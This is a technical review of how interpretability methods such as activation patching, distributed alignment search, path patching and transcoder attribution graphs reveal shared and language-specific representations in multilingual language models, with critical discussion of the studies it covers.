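Researchers copy an internal state from the model's run on a source prompt, S, into its run on a receiving prompt, T. The later layers then continue from the altered state. If the answer to S is "Paris" and the output for T moves towards "Paris", the copied state contained information that distinguishes the two prompts. Researchers usually repeat this for many layers and several token positions.

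A swap can reveal only what differs between the two runs, so the choice of prompts determines what researchers can learn from it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of copying states into "The Colosseum is in" from two other prompts. Copying from "The Louvre is in" shows where the model handles the landmark, while copying from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence shows where it handles the language and may leave the recall of the fact unchanged.

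The researcher also needs an outcome measure. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer a difference in logits, such as

F = logit("Paris") − logit("Rome")

because most components add to logits, whereas the same addition of 2 can raise a probability by 1 or by 40 percentage points, depending on where it started. But F also rises if the patch simply damages the model and lowers the logit of "Rome", so it is worth checking both logits. According to *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), different measures and methods can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

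The direction of the swap also affects what it tests. Copying a state from a run that works into one that fails tests whether the state is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. Suppose two attention heads each supply the gender of "neige", and either is enough. Restoring one head in a failing run brings back "blanche", but disrupting one head in a working run changes nothing. If the model needed both heads, restoring one would not bring back "blanche", but disrupting one would remove it.

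### A book in one run and a lemon in the other

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used word translation to test whether a model can vary the concept and the language independently. Each prompt gave Llama 2 7B five example translations and then a new word. In a typical pair, the source run translated "book" from German to Italian and the receiving run translated "lemon" from French to Chinese. They tracked the probability of each of the two concepts in each of the two output languages, counting all the synonyms listed in BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary.

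They first copied the state at the last token of the prompt, one layer at a time, for 200 pairs of prompts.

| Layer of the swap | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| From about 16 to 31 | "Book" in Italian |

Swapping the states makes no difference up to layer 11. Even states from prompts with random words in random languages do no harm there, so the last token's state seems to contain only the layout of the prompt at that depth. It starts to contain the output language at about layer 12 and the concept at about layer 16. The model never outputs "book" in Chinese, because by the time the state contains "book" it also contains the instruction to write Italian.

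The researchers copied the model's internal states for the German word "Buch" ("book") to the position of the French word for "lemon", from a chosen layer onward. The model then gave a high probability to the Chinese word for "book", as long as the copying started no later than layer 15. After that layer, information about the French word had already reached the last token.

We would expect this result if the model had a shared concept of a book, but also if it represented "book" differently in each language. If the swap starts at layer 0, the receiving run in effect contains "Buch" where the French word used to be, and a model with a separate German-to-Chinese mechanism could translate it.

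### The test with averages

Dumas and colleagues then replaced the single source state with an average over five prompts for the same concept. The input languages were German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and the output languages were Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean. Suppose the state for a word is the sum of a concept part z_C and a language part z_ℓ. The average is then

(1/5) Σ_ℓ (z_C + z_ℓ) = z_C + (1/5) Σ_ℓ z_ℓ

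so the concept keeps its full strength while each language part shrinks to a fifth. If each language instead had its own unrelated representation of "book", the average would be a mixture containing a fifth of each, and a mechanism for translating German into Chinese would have little to work with.

The probability of "book" in Chinese rose, whereas a clear fall would have counted against a shared concept. It also rose in Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 1.5 7B, Llama 2 70B and Aya-23 8B. Averaging over five German-to-Italian prompts with different example words produced no such rise, so the gain came from combining languages rather than from averaging itself. Dumas and colleagues compare the effect to majority voting, in which the other languages correct a word that the model represents badly in one language.

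The averaged states also worked in a less constrained task, writing definitions. When researchers inserted them at the position of another word in a prompt that asked for a definition, the model defined the averaged concept. These definitions scored about as well as those it wrote when given the word itself, or slightly better, on an automatic measure of similarity to reference definitions.

Part of the rise may come from the model copying its input, since one of the five input words was in Chinese, the language of the answer. An average without Chinese would be a cleaner test. Copying can't explain the earlier result, in which a single German source was enough.

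The experiment is good evidence against fully separate processing but, like other swaps, it can't distinguish a shared middle from an English pivot. It also used only simple concepts that are easy to picture and that most languages have a word for. Dumas and colleagues mention the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods, as the kind of concept they didn't test.

Models also do not always determine the language before the content. The stage at which "lemon" comes out in Italian was smaller in Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 1.5, which suggests that these models determine the language and the concept closer to the same time. Dumas and colleagues also cite a factual-recall study by Fierro and colleagues that found the opposite order.

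Swapping states might work even between models that were trained separately. *Do Monolingual Language Models Learn Cross-Lingual Universal Conceptual Representations?* inserts states from a small model trained on one language into a separately trained model of another, without learning any conversion between them. Using CKA, it finds that the states of such models are aligned, and that the alignment is stronger with more training data and between related languages. Some of the similarity between languages inside a multilingual model could therefore arise because people write about similar things in every language.

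### Four donors for the same position

A hidden state contains many kinds of information, so a successful swap doesn't by itself show which kind caused the effect. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, addressed this by comparing several donor states, which replace or alter the original state.

Researchers looked for sentences that Gemma 3 4B translates well in one direction and badly in another. For example, the model might turn a Hindi sentence into good English but fail on the same sentence in Kashmiri. They built 22 such pairs of directions. In each pair, they altered the failing run at one layer and one position, the colon at the end of the prompt. They did this only for the first generated token and let the model write the rest normally.

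In the table, g_i and f_i are the states from the good and failing runs on sentence i. A bar marks an average over all sentences, and γ restores the length a vector loses in averaging.

| Donor | New state in the failing run | Content it brings from the good run |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | g_i | The right sentence |
| Shuffled | g_k | A different sentence |
| Average | γḡ | No particular sentence |
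| Difference vector | f_i + (ḡ − f̄) | No particular sentence |

The shuffled donor is decisive because it differs from the matched donor only in the sentence. Both come from successful runs with the same target language and prompt format. If they work equally well, the effect can't depend on the sentence's content, but if only the matched donor works, the content matters. The average donor is a less clean test because an average may be unlike any state the model normally produces, while a shuffled donor is always a state the model actually produced.

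### English, then content, then other languages

The first result covers six pairs in which the good run translated into English and the failing run translated into another language. Qian and Scherrer scored the output against a correct English translation using chrF++, which measures character and word overlap on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows how much the score improved over the unpatched run.

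| Donor | Layer 15 | Layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | 8.0 | 28.5 |
| Shuffled | 7.8 | 28.5 |
| Average | 5.8 | 31.8 |
| Difference vector | 6.7 | 29.4 |

Swapping in a state from an unrelated sentence fixed the failing run as well as a state from the same sentence did, so the fix did not depend on the good run's representation of that sentence. The swap made the model write in English, and its later layers could still get the right sentence from the rest of the prompt. The difference vector also works, so this switch behaves like a single direction that is the same for every sentence.

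Content appears one layer later. In seven pairs, both runs had the same target language, so a swap couldn't improve the output by changing the language. At layer 17, the matched donor raised chrF++ by 1.79 points and the shuffled donor lowered it by 2.35. The drop suggests that the wrong sentence's content had started to displace the right sentence's content.

The same thing happened on questions from the Belebele reading test that the model had answered correctly in one language and incorrectly in another. Because of this selection, its accuracy without a patch was only 0.10. With the matched donor, accuracy was 0.22 at layer 16 and 0.71 at layer 17. With the shuffled and average donors, it levelled off at 0.26 and 0.24, close to guessing.

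This jump doesn't show that the content is in a form common to all languages. Belebele's answers are the letters A to D in every language, so by layer 17 the state might contain little more than "C". In the translation pairs with the same target language, it might contain the first word of the English answer. Dumas's experiments are better evidence, since the model had to output the concept in a language that the source run wasn't producing.

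When the good run's target was neither English nor another well-resourced language in Latin script, the output language mostly changed only if the swap was at layers 22 to 24, and often not even then. At best, the swap produced Chinese instead of Khmer in 44% of cases, Swedish instead of Norwegian Nynorsk in 12% and Russian instead of Ukrainian in 8%. The last two pairs switched so rarely that the case for layer 24 also depends on the logit lens, which shows Cyrillic letters and characters specific to one of two related languages becoming more likely at about that layer.

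The state at layer 16 must already differ between runs that target English and runs that target, for example, Chinese, because copying it from one run to another would otherwise change nothing. Qian and Scherrer call this signal an English default. A more cautious interpretation is that the model has determined by layer 16 whether to write English, and selects a particular other language later.

The order was the same in two other models:

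| | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 34 | 32 | 32 |
| Switch to English | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Content | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Choice between related languages | 24 | 28 | 24 |
| Belebele accuracy, matched / shuffled donor at the last layer | 0.87 / 0.27 | 0.99 / 0.25 | 0.98 / 0.23 |

In Llama 3.1, the switch to English built up over layers 10 to 13, and the matched donor already had a small advantage at layer 13. This fits Dumas's finding that Llama 3 separates language and concept less sharply than Llama 2.

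### When sparse features and causal effects don't match

Qian and Scherrer also asked whether a few sparse features carry the switch to English in Gemma. They took r = ḡ − f̄, the direction that produces the switch, and measured how much of it the top k features can reconstruct:

R² = 1 − min_β ‖r − Xβ‖² / ‖r‖²

The columns of X are the features' directions, and β is the best set of weights for them. R² is 1 if the features can rebuild r exactly and 0 if r is at right angles to all of them. With 50 features, R² was 0.80 at layer 13, 0.48 at layer 15, 0.54 at layer 16 and 0.76 at layer 17. The fit was worst at layers 15 and 16, where the switch happens.

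Editing the features also failed. Adding English features, removing the other language's features, or doing both produced English in only 0–5% of outputs, compared with 76–97% for the matched, average and difference-vector donors at the same layer. This is a problem for attempts to find a model's language control in a sparse dictionary. It would also help explain why Deng and colleagues did well by using features only to decide when to add an ordinary steering vector.

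For closely related languages, the mismatch was reversed. At layers 24 and 25, 50 features captured 91–95% of the direction that separates Swedish from Nynorsk or Russian from Ukrainian, but changing them didn't change the output language. This null result is weaker evidence than it seems, because even patching in the full matched state changed the language in only 6–7% of cases, compared with 0–3% without a patch, so a few of its features were unlikely to do much better.

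Features were more useful for confirming at which layer content appears. The researchers subtracted from each matched donor the features that were active on only some sentences. At layer 16, this raised the score for translation into English by 4.60 points, as if it had removed noise. It lowered the score by 3.58 points at layer 17 and by 18.48 points at layer 28. Removing the same amount from random features did more harm at every layer tested, so the damage depended on which features were removed.

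These results depend on the dictionary, and the ones for Qwen and Llama reconstructed the last token's state much less accurately than Gemma's did. Editing the features in Qwen also failed to produce English. The researchers did not run the test on Llama because they considered its dictionary too inaccurate.

### Learning which part of a state to swap

Swapping the whole state is too coarse for studying grammar, because the state at "men" contains the plural along with other information about the word and its context. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns which part of the state to swap. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed set of coordinates.

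Boguraev and colleagues used the simplest version, with a single direction a of length 1. If b is a state in the receiving run and s the state at the same place in the source run, the new state is

b′ = b + (a · s − a · b) a

For example, let a = (0.6, 0.8), b = (2, 1) and s = (1, 8). The values along a are 2 for b and 7 for s, so the patch adds 5a = (3, 4) and gives b′ = (5, 5). b′ has the source's value along a and is otherwise the same as b.

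The researchers learned the direction a from pairs such as "The man near the cabinet" and "The men near the cabinet". Patching along a from the plural run into the singular run should make the model continue with "are" instead of "is". They adjusted a by gradient descent to make "are" as likely as possible, for 100 steps with four pairs per step, and left the model's weights unchanged. Unlike a probe, which learns a direction that predicts a label, DAS learns a direction that changes the output.

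To test across languages, the researchers reuse the direction a without further training. For instance, they take a direction learned from English, compute s from the Italian "Gli uomini vicino alla tavola" (the men near the table) and b from "L'uomo vicino alla tavola" (the man near the table), and check whether the model's prediction changes from "è" (is) to "sono" (are).

| Construction | English example | Languages |
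|---|---|---|
| Number agreement | The man / men near the cabinet **is / are** | 12 |
| Pronoun gender | James / Mary lied because **he / she** | 13 |
| Filler-gap | I know that / what she saw **the / .** | 7 |

In the filler-gap sentences, "what" is already the object of "saw", so the sentence can end there. The study covers fifteen languages, including Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Farsi, and four models with about 1 to 3.4 billion weights. Two are explicitly multilingual, mGPT and Tiny Aya, and the other two are small versions of Llama 3.2.

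### How far a direction transfers

The researchers measured how much each patch shifted the odds towards the source run's answer on 100 new pairs, and compared this with two controls. For the random-label control, they kept the sentences but measured the odds of unrelated words, such as "dog" and "give", instead of "is" and "are". A direction that separated any two words it was trained to separate, or that generally disturbed the output, might shift these odds too. For the other-construction control, they applied a direction learned from one construction to the other two, for example a number direction to pronoun gender.

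Directions transferred to other languages significantly better than to either control, for every construction, model and position in the sentence. Patches worked at early words in early layers and at the last words before the answer in late layers, which is consistent with information moving forward through the sentence from layer to layer.

Boguraev and colleagues found that transfer was weaker between languages whose syntactic properties, as recorded in a typological database, were further apart. This held at all nine positions they tested, after allowing for general differences between models and between languages. Language family predicted transfer less reliably. Transfer within a family was significantly stronger than transfer to all languages at some positions in the agreement tasks, but at none in the filler-gap task.

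In mGPT, whose training data are public, they also looked at which languages transfer best. Languages whose directions worked well in other languages also tended to respond to directions from them. These hubs were mostly the languages closest to the rest of the set (correlations of 0.59 to 0.85 across the three constructions). The amount of training text was a weaker predictor for number agreement and filler-gaps (about 0.2) but a good one for pronoun gender (0.72). The number agreement and filler-gap results don't support the idea that models process grammar through English, since one might then expect the language with the most data to be the main hub. However, these results are based on only 7 to 12 languages.

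### Grammar or word translation?

The learned direction may reflect vocabulary more than grammar. The sentences in different languages are close counterparts, and a model could have similar states for "are" and "sono" because they are translations. A direction that pushes the output towards "are" might then push it towards "sono" even if the model had no general representation of plural subjects. Something similar happened in the paper that introduced DAS, where a direction that seemed to represent whether one word entails another turned out to break down into parts that represented the words' identities.

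Boguraev and colleagues raise this objection themselves and give two replies. The first is a test with answer words they hadn't used in training, such as "has" and "have". For number agreement, directions still transferred better across languages than to either control, which is fairly strong evidence that the directions change number and not just one pair of verbs. The evidence is weaker for filler-gap sentences, where transfer was significantly better than the random-label control in only 4 of 12 comparisons. The researchers attribute this partly to the small number of languages. They couldn't run the test for gender because they found no suitable alternatives to "he" and "she" across the languages, so the objection is strongest there.

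Their second reply, that word translation wouldn't lead to stronger transfer between languages with similar grammar, is less convincing. In their own data, languages with similar grammar also share more tokens and more cognates, words with a common origin such as English "man" and Dutch "man", and a model may well align their vocabularies more closely. Transfer between languages with different scripts also beat the controls, so shared tokens can't be the whole explanation, but translation equivalents could still contribute.

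One could test this by learning a direction for number from verbs and measuring its effect on adjectives or pronouns in another language. Even then, DAS would reveal only part of the mechanism. Boguraev and colleagues note that English distinguishes singular from plural, while Arabic also has a dual form for two things. Poor transfer from English to Arabic might reflect the dual, but DAS wouldn't show how the model represents it.

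### States the model would never produce

A patched run combines states that don't normally occur together. In Dumas's experiment, the state for "book" is inserted into a run on a prompt about a lemon. This mostly makes failures hard to interpret, since a mismatched state can disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to the research question. It is less of a problem when the patch produces a specific, correct answer, such as "book" in Chinese.

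DAS is more vulnerable because it searches for any direction along which patching has the intended effect. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how such a search can succeed through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Suppose the state for an input x is (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second coordinate plus the third. The first coordinate doesn't affect the output, and the second is always zero, so the output normally depends only on the third. Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along a = (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output from 1 to 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as in the source run. The patch used information from the first coordinate to change the second, which changed the output, although the model normally uses neither coordinate.

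This also happens in real models. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a case in which patching a learned direction in an MLP lowered the logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the MLP's whole output had only a small effect. It also mentions a reply in which Wu and colleagues argue that such effects can still be meaningful.

Transfer between languages offers some protection because the size of the push, a · s − a · b, comes from the receiving language's own sentences. If singular and plural Italian sentences had the same value along a, the direction learned from English, the patch would do nothing. Successful transfer therefore means that number changes the Italian states along a and that later layers respond to a push in that direction. But as in the small example, one part of a could track number while another part has the effect. Swapping the whole state at the same layer and position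 is a useful check. If that has much less effect than the learned direction, the direction probably works through an unused pathway.

Conversely, a patch can have little or no effect even though the information matters. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which take over when a researcher disrupts the heads that normally do a task. In one study they cite, the backup heads made up for about 70% of the lost effect. Information can also be available at other tokens. Qian and Scherrer overwrote a single token, but the five example translations and the name of the target language remained in the prompt, so later layers could recover the target language, Nynorsk, from these. They accept that a null result at one position doesn't mean the signal is absent from the model. Patching several positions and layers together might show whether the choice between Nynorsk and Swedish really happens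 as late as layer 24.

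## Tracing circuits in several languages

A successful patch shows that the state at one place affects the output, but not how the information got there or which later components use it. Suppose copying the state at "neige" into another French run turns "blanc" into "blanche". One attention head might carry the gender to the end of the prompt, where an MLP picks the ending, or a later head might carry the meaning and the gender together. A circuit claim has to specify which route the model uses by naming the components involved, what each one passes on, and which components receive it.

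Circuits are a stricter test of whether languages share mechanisms, because a model could respond to the same patches in French and Hindi through different heads, or use the same head for different jobs in each language.

### Path patching

When researchers patch a head's output in the ordinary way, the change reaches every later component. Path patching restricts it to one connection. The researcher runs a clean prompt and a corrupted one that differs in some detail, and saves the activations from both. Suppose head A comes before head B. B's input x_B is the residual stream, a sum that includes A's output a, so the researcher can recompute it as

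x_B′ = x_B − a_clean + a_corrupted

and keep everything else that B reads at its clean value. B then produces a new output, and the researcher checks whether the right answer's lead over the wrong one shrinks. If patching A everywhere lowers that lead by 3 logits and patching only its connection to B lowers it by 2, most of A's effect goes through B. To find a whole circuit, researchers work backwards. They first test each head's direct path to the output, then treat the most important heads as receivers and look for the heads that feed them.

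The circuit researchers find depends heavily on how they construct the two prompts. *The Same but Different* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) therefore also uses information flow routes, which estimate each head's contribution to the residual stream from a single run. This method needs no prompt pairs, but it tends to find larger circuits with more general-purpose components.

### The same task in English and Chinese

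Zhang and colleagues' first task uses sentences such as "Susan and Mary went to the bar. Susan gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild*, a 2022 study of GPT-2, had traced a circuit for this task. Some attention heads detect that "Susan" occurs twice, others reduce later heads' attention to that name, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name. For the Chinese version, Zhang and colleagues had ChatGPT translate fifteen templates and the names, and native speakers checked the translations.

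BLOOM-560M preferred the right name in 100% of the English sentences and 95% of the Chinese ones. Across 50 examples per language, the researchers counted how often each head made a large contribution. The correlation between the English and Chinese counts was 0.72, compared with 0.48 between this task and a past-tense task, both in English. Path patching then showed that the shared heads mostly had the same functions in both languages. The 0.48 correlation shows that heads overlap a lot even between unrelated tasks, and some of the heads that English and Chinese share were also active in the past-tense task.

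Zhang and colleagues also compared GPT-2 small with a Chinese model that has the same architecture but was trained separately. The two models had nearly the same circuit. Differences included a type of head in the Chinese model that directly suppresses the repeated name. Matching heads in the two models have the same functions but different weights, whereas BLOOM uses the same heads, and therefore the same weights, for both languages. The comparison suggests that a matching algorithm is weak evidence of transfer between languages, because two models can learn it independently.

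### Where only English marks the tense

The researchers based the second task on a grammatical difference between English and Chinese. "Now I walk. Yesterday I also" should continue with "walked", but in the Chinese equivalent the verb stays the same. They switched to Qwen2-0.5B, which is better at Chinese than BLOOM, and used 62 regular verbs. They then removed components from the model and recorded how the verbs' ranks changed among the possible next words.

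| Components removed | Effect in English | Effect in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Two "past-tense" heads in layer 19 | Present-tense verbs rise 83 places, the correct verb hardly moves | The correct verb rises 5 places |
| Three "copy" heads in layer 21 | Past-tense verbs fall 142 places, present-tense ones 221 | Verbs fall 202 places |
| MLPs from layer 20 onwards | The correct verb ranks first in 18% of cases instead of 58% | It ranks first in 24% of cases instead of about 25% |

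The copy heads promote the verb in both languages, while the past-tense heads and the late MLPs mostly matter in English. Removing the MLPs reduced the share of English cases in which the model ranked the past form above the present form from 97% to 47%, which is close to chance.

This is good evidence that a model can use a largely common circuit and add parts where one language needs an extra step. The extra parts may not be specific to English, though, because the past-tense heads also promote Chinese verbs followed by "了", which often marks a completed action. The Chinese templates don't require "了". Repeating the test with Chinese sentences that do would show whether these heads handle English endings or a more general idea of the past.

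### From heads to graphs of features

A late MLP contains thousands of neurons, so learning that "the late MLPs" inflect a verb isn't very informative. Sparse features are smaller units, but Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, point out that each one usually combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Tracing one feature's effect on another through an MLP therefore gives either a huge circuit or one that holds only for the current input. Transcoders avoid this because their features replace the MLP's computation.

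Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, turn this idea into a procedure for drawing attribution graphs. They use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read at one layer and can write to that layer's MLP output and all later ones. If f_k holds the feature activations at layer k, the estimated MLP output at layer ℓ is

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} D_{k→ℓ} f_k

where the matrix D_{k→ℓ} holds the directions that layer-k features write to layer ℓ. Putting ŷ_ℓ in place of every MLP output gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer test model, the largest replacement gave the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts, after the researchers had left out the very easy ones.

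Because half is not enough to explain a particular answer, they build a local replacement model for each prompt. They add the missing part, y_ℓ − ŷ_ℓ, at each layer and token as an "error node", and fix the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The output then matches the original exactly, but only because the error nodes correct every difference, so the match doesn't show that the features work the way the model does.

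With attention and normalisation frozen, one feature's direct effect on another is linear. The edge from source feature s to target feature t has the score

A(s→t) = a_s Σ_ℓ e_t · (J_ℓ d_{s,ℓ})

Here a_s is the source's activation, d_{s,ℓ} is the vector it writes at layer ℓ, e_t is the direction the target reads, and J_ℓ is the fixed map that carries a vector from one place to the other through attention and the residual stream. For example, let a source with activation 2 write (1, 0.5) at one layer. A frozen head carries 0.4 of this to the target's token, and the target reads along (3, −1). The score is

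2 × 0.4 × (3 × 1 − 1 × 0.5) = 2

The scores of all edges into a feature, including those from error nodes and input tokens, add up to the feature's input before the activation threshold is applied.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers rank nodes and edges by their direct and indirect influence on the output and drop the weakest. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and loses a fifth of the explained behaviour. People then sort the hundreds of remaining nodes by hand into groups with similar meanings. The resulting diagram is a hypothesis, which the researchers test by changing the features in the original model.

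### An antonym in three languages

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, using a transcoder with 30 million features. The paper compared graphs for the prompt 'The opposite of "small" is "' and its French and Chinese translations.

The three graphs have much the same structure. Features for small size are active on "small", "petit" or "小", and features for antonyms are active at the end of the prompt. Together, these two groups lead to features that promote words for "large". Separately, features for an opening quotation mark in English, French or Chinese track the language and help select "large", "grand" or "大". The researchers then replaced each part in turn.

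| Part replaced | New features | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | "Synonym" instead of "antonym", from an English prompt | A synonym of "small", in the prompt's language |
| Word | "Hot" instead of "small", from an English prompt | An antonym of "hot", in the prompt's language |
| Language | Early language features from another language | The antonym of "small", in the new language |

These swaps are more specific than copying a whole hidden state because each one changes a single part of the computation and leaves the others working. The first swap required unnaturally high activations. The output changed in all three languages when the synonym features reached around four times their normal activation, and the researchers set them to six times.

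Like other swaps, these can't show whether the middle of the computation is shared across languages or runs through English. Lindsey and colleagues base their case for shared features on when those features are active. Of the 27 features in the groups they had labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, though only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. The 20 of 27 figure covers only these preselected groups, so it doesn't estimate how much of the whole computation is shared.

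Lindsey and colleagues also found that English has a special role at the output. The features for "large" often connect more strongly to the English word than to its translations, which depend more on features for saying a particular word in a particular language. The English quotation-mark features work partly by suppressing features that would favour the French word for "large", for example, over the English one. They conclude that Haiku's middle layers are multilingual and that English is the default output. This is close to what Qian and Scherrer found by swapping whole states in Gemma, where the switch to English came before the choice of any other particular language.

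### How much of the computation is shared

To look beyond single prompts, Lindsey and colleagues had Claude translate paragraphs on many topics into French and Chinese, and recorded every feature active anywhere in each version. Like Brinkmann's team, they measured overlap by dividing the number of features active in both versions by the number active in at least one. They compared this with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages, since some features, such as those for common punctuation, would be active in both anyway.

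Translations shared few features in the first and last layers and many more in the middle. Haiku's overlap was higher than a smaller model's, most clearly for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, pairs that don't share an alphabet. Lindsey and colleagues interpret this as an increase with scale. That is plausible, but they compare only two models, each with its own transcoder, so a better transcoder or different training data could explain some of the gap.

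Cho, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Language over Content*, report a very different result. They turned 50 questions about everyday culture into unfinished statements such as "The most famous football player in the UK is". They asked about seven countries, in each country's language, and treated the English of the US and UK as two languages, along with two varieties each of Spanish and Korean. For each statement they built a graph of Gemma 2 2B using separate transcoders for each layer. They rescaled the edge scores to sum to one in absolute value and compared two graphs by weighted overlap:

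J = Σ min(w, w′) / Σ max(w, w′)

where w and w′ are the weights of the same edge in the two graphs.

J was only 0.01 to 0.03 for the same statement in English, Spanish, Chinese and Korean, but ranged from 0.04 to 0.60 when the country changed and the language didn't. Cho and colleagues conclude that language affects the model's internal paths much more than content does.

Part of the difference from Haiku comes from the measure. An edge counts as shared only if both of its ends are shared, so if half of a graph's features recur in another language, perhaps a quarter of its edges will. Edges from input tokens can hardly recur between English and Chinese, whereas two English statements that differ only in the country share most of their words. Without a baseline from unrelated statements in two languages, it is hard to tell whether 0.02 is low or close to the most one could expect.

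Some of the scores also suggest that small differences in wording matter a lot. Graphs for questions about South and North Korea overlapped by 0.44 to 0.57 when the question was in English, Spanish or Chinese, but by only 0.10 and 0.04 in the two varieties of Korean. Cho and colleagues have no explanation for this. They made no interventions, so a small shared core could still produce the answer. Still, anyone who claims that models use "the same circuit" in two languages should specify which parts they mean, because most of the edges in these graphs differ.

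### Models with and without English

The researchers who studied Haiku and Gemma couldn't change the models' training data. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained their own models in English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. Four were GPT-2-style models with 12 layers and about 178 million weights, trained on web text. English's share of the training data ranged from 90% down to 20%, and the other four languages split the rest equally. Another four models had 4 layers and about 68 million weights, and were trained on simple children's stories translated into all five languages. A ninth model was trained on equal parts French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English.

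The researchers trained the tokeniser on equal amounts of each language and fitted the transcoders to activations sampled equally from each. This avoids the gaps that a dictionary trained mostly on English text can have.

To measure how multilingual a feature is, the researchers used nearly the same entropy as the LAPE score for neurons, but counted 16-token sequences instead of tokens. They divided it by log 5, so a feature active in only one language scores 0, one equally active in two scores log 2 / log 5 = 0.43, and one equally active in all five scores 1. They then averaged the scores over each layer, giving more weight to features that are active more often.

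In the 12-layer models, the average rose from the early layers to the middle and fell again towards the output, whatever the share of English. The model without English, which peaked in layers 5 and 6, and Llama 3.2 1B showed the same pattern. In the 4-layer models, all layers had similar scores.

The model trained without English is the most valuable part of the study because it had no English to use as a pivot. It shows that shared features can develop in the middle layers without English. Harrasse and colleagues call the shared representation a "pivot language", but they don't mean an actual language. This result doesn't show that models trained on 90% English work the same way. In those models, the features of other languages overlapped more with English features, at 84% compared with 77% at lower English shares. The non-English languages overlapped even more with each other, at about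 89%.

Harrasse and colleagues call the shared middle an "architectural property". That goes beyond their evidence, because all their models had the same basic architecture and all the training data described the same world in several languages. The 4-layer models suggest that depth matters, but they also differ from the others in size and training text. Training a 12-layer model on the stories would help separate these factors.

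A high entropy score shows that a feature is active in many languages, but not that it represents the same content in them. For example, a feature for commas would score close to 1 if all five languages use commas about equally, and its high activation rate would give it a lot of weight. Lindsey's comparison of translated and unrelated paragraphs handles this problem better.

The graphs for individual prompts partly make up for it. The prompts include lists of weekdays, a list of the seasons and sentences such as "I prefer drinking tea to drinking". Clusters of features in the middle layers were active in several languages and had related meanings, while most early and late clusters belonged to one language. Determiners such as "the" mostly had circuits specific to each language, in line with Schut's finding that function words rarely go through English. In some graphs from the 90% English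 model, the late layers contained no English cluster.

The researchers also report that features linked the Arabic word "qalb" (heart) to an older sense of "change", and suggest that the model had recovered a deep etymological relation. A simpler explanation is that "heart" and the related verb "to turn over" are normally spelled with the same three letters in Arabic, so the model would often receive the same tokens for both.

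### Changing the language in late layers

Harrasse and colleagues found a few features in the last layers that are active on 50–100% of the tokens in one language. A linear function of early features and token embeddings can predict their activity, so language information seems to travel through the network alongside the content. English had fewer of these features when it dominated the training data, which again suggests that the model needs to mark English less explicitly when it is the default.

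The researchers tested them on prompts such as the list of seasons. They set one language's late features to zero and added another language's, using activations from the translated prompt. This considerably raised the rank of the right word in the new language, but they typically had to change more features or try a range of strengths to make it the top prediction. The paper's conclusion that such interventions "reliably" shift the output language is therefore somewhat overstated. Lindsey and colleagues changed the language in Haiku through early features, which leaves more layers for the change to take effect.

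If the middle layers are shared, it is less clear why the models still do worse outside English. Harrasse and colleagues fine-tuned a base model separately on Arabic, Chinese and German. They then continued training the base model's transcoder on each new model's activations and looked for features whose directions had changed. Most of the change was in late layers, where the strongly changed features came to favour target-language words more. They also use over 40 example circuits to illustrate that activating groups of changed features can help the original model retrieve the right answer.

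They conclude that weak late features cause much of the gap, and that tokenisation adds to it. Their tokeniser still split many Arabic words into small pieces despite its balanced training data, and the layers up to layer 3 mostly put those pieces back together. But fine-tuning on Arabic text trains a model to predict Arabic words, so the late layers would probably change even if the original problem were elsewhere. Continuing the transcoder's training on the unchanged model would show how far the transcoder's features drift without any fine-tuning.

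### When a question takes two steps

Attribution graphs show what information attention moves between tokens but not why a head attends where it does. They therefore leave out an important step in the antonym circuit, where the antonym features seem to lead to "large" by changing where heads attend. *Bridging the Language Gap* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that includes such steps. It estimates patching effects with gradients, traces important heads and neurons backwards from the output, and then traces what determined each head's attention.

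They applied it to questions that need two facts, mostly in Qwen2.5-7B. For example, when asked for the capital of the country where the actress Anna Faris is a citizen, the model correctly answered "Washington" in English but answered "Toronto" in Italian. Neurons related to America were important in the English run, and neurons related to Canada were important in the Italian run. When the researchers amplified the America neurons tenfold and suppressed the Canada neurons in the Italian run, the answer changed to "Washington".

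Across 100 questions, many of the important neurons were the same in different languages. English, Chinese, Japanese and Arabic also shared 70% of their ten most important attention heads. Removing the top 40 heads cut accuracy to almost zero, while removing random heads had little effect. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model stores the knowledge in a form shared across languages, but that its heads fail to route information to the right neurons in some languages.

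The Italian example supports only part of this. The intervention supplied the missing step, America, so it shows that the model can get from America to Washington in an Italian prompt, but not that it could have found Faris's citizenship in one. Toronto isn't the capital of Canada either, so picking the wrong country can't be the whole error.

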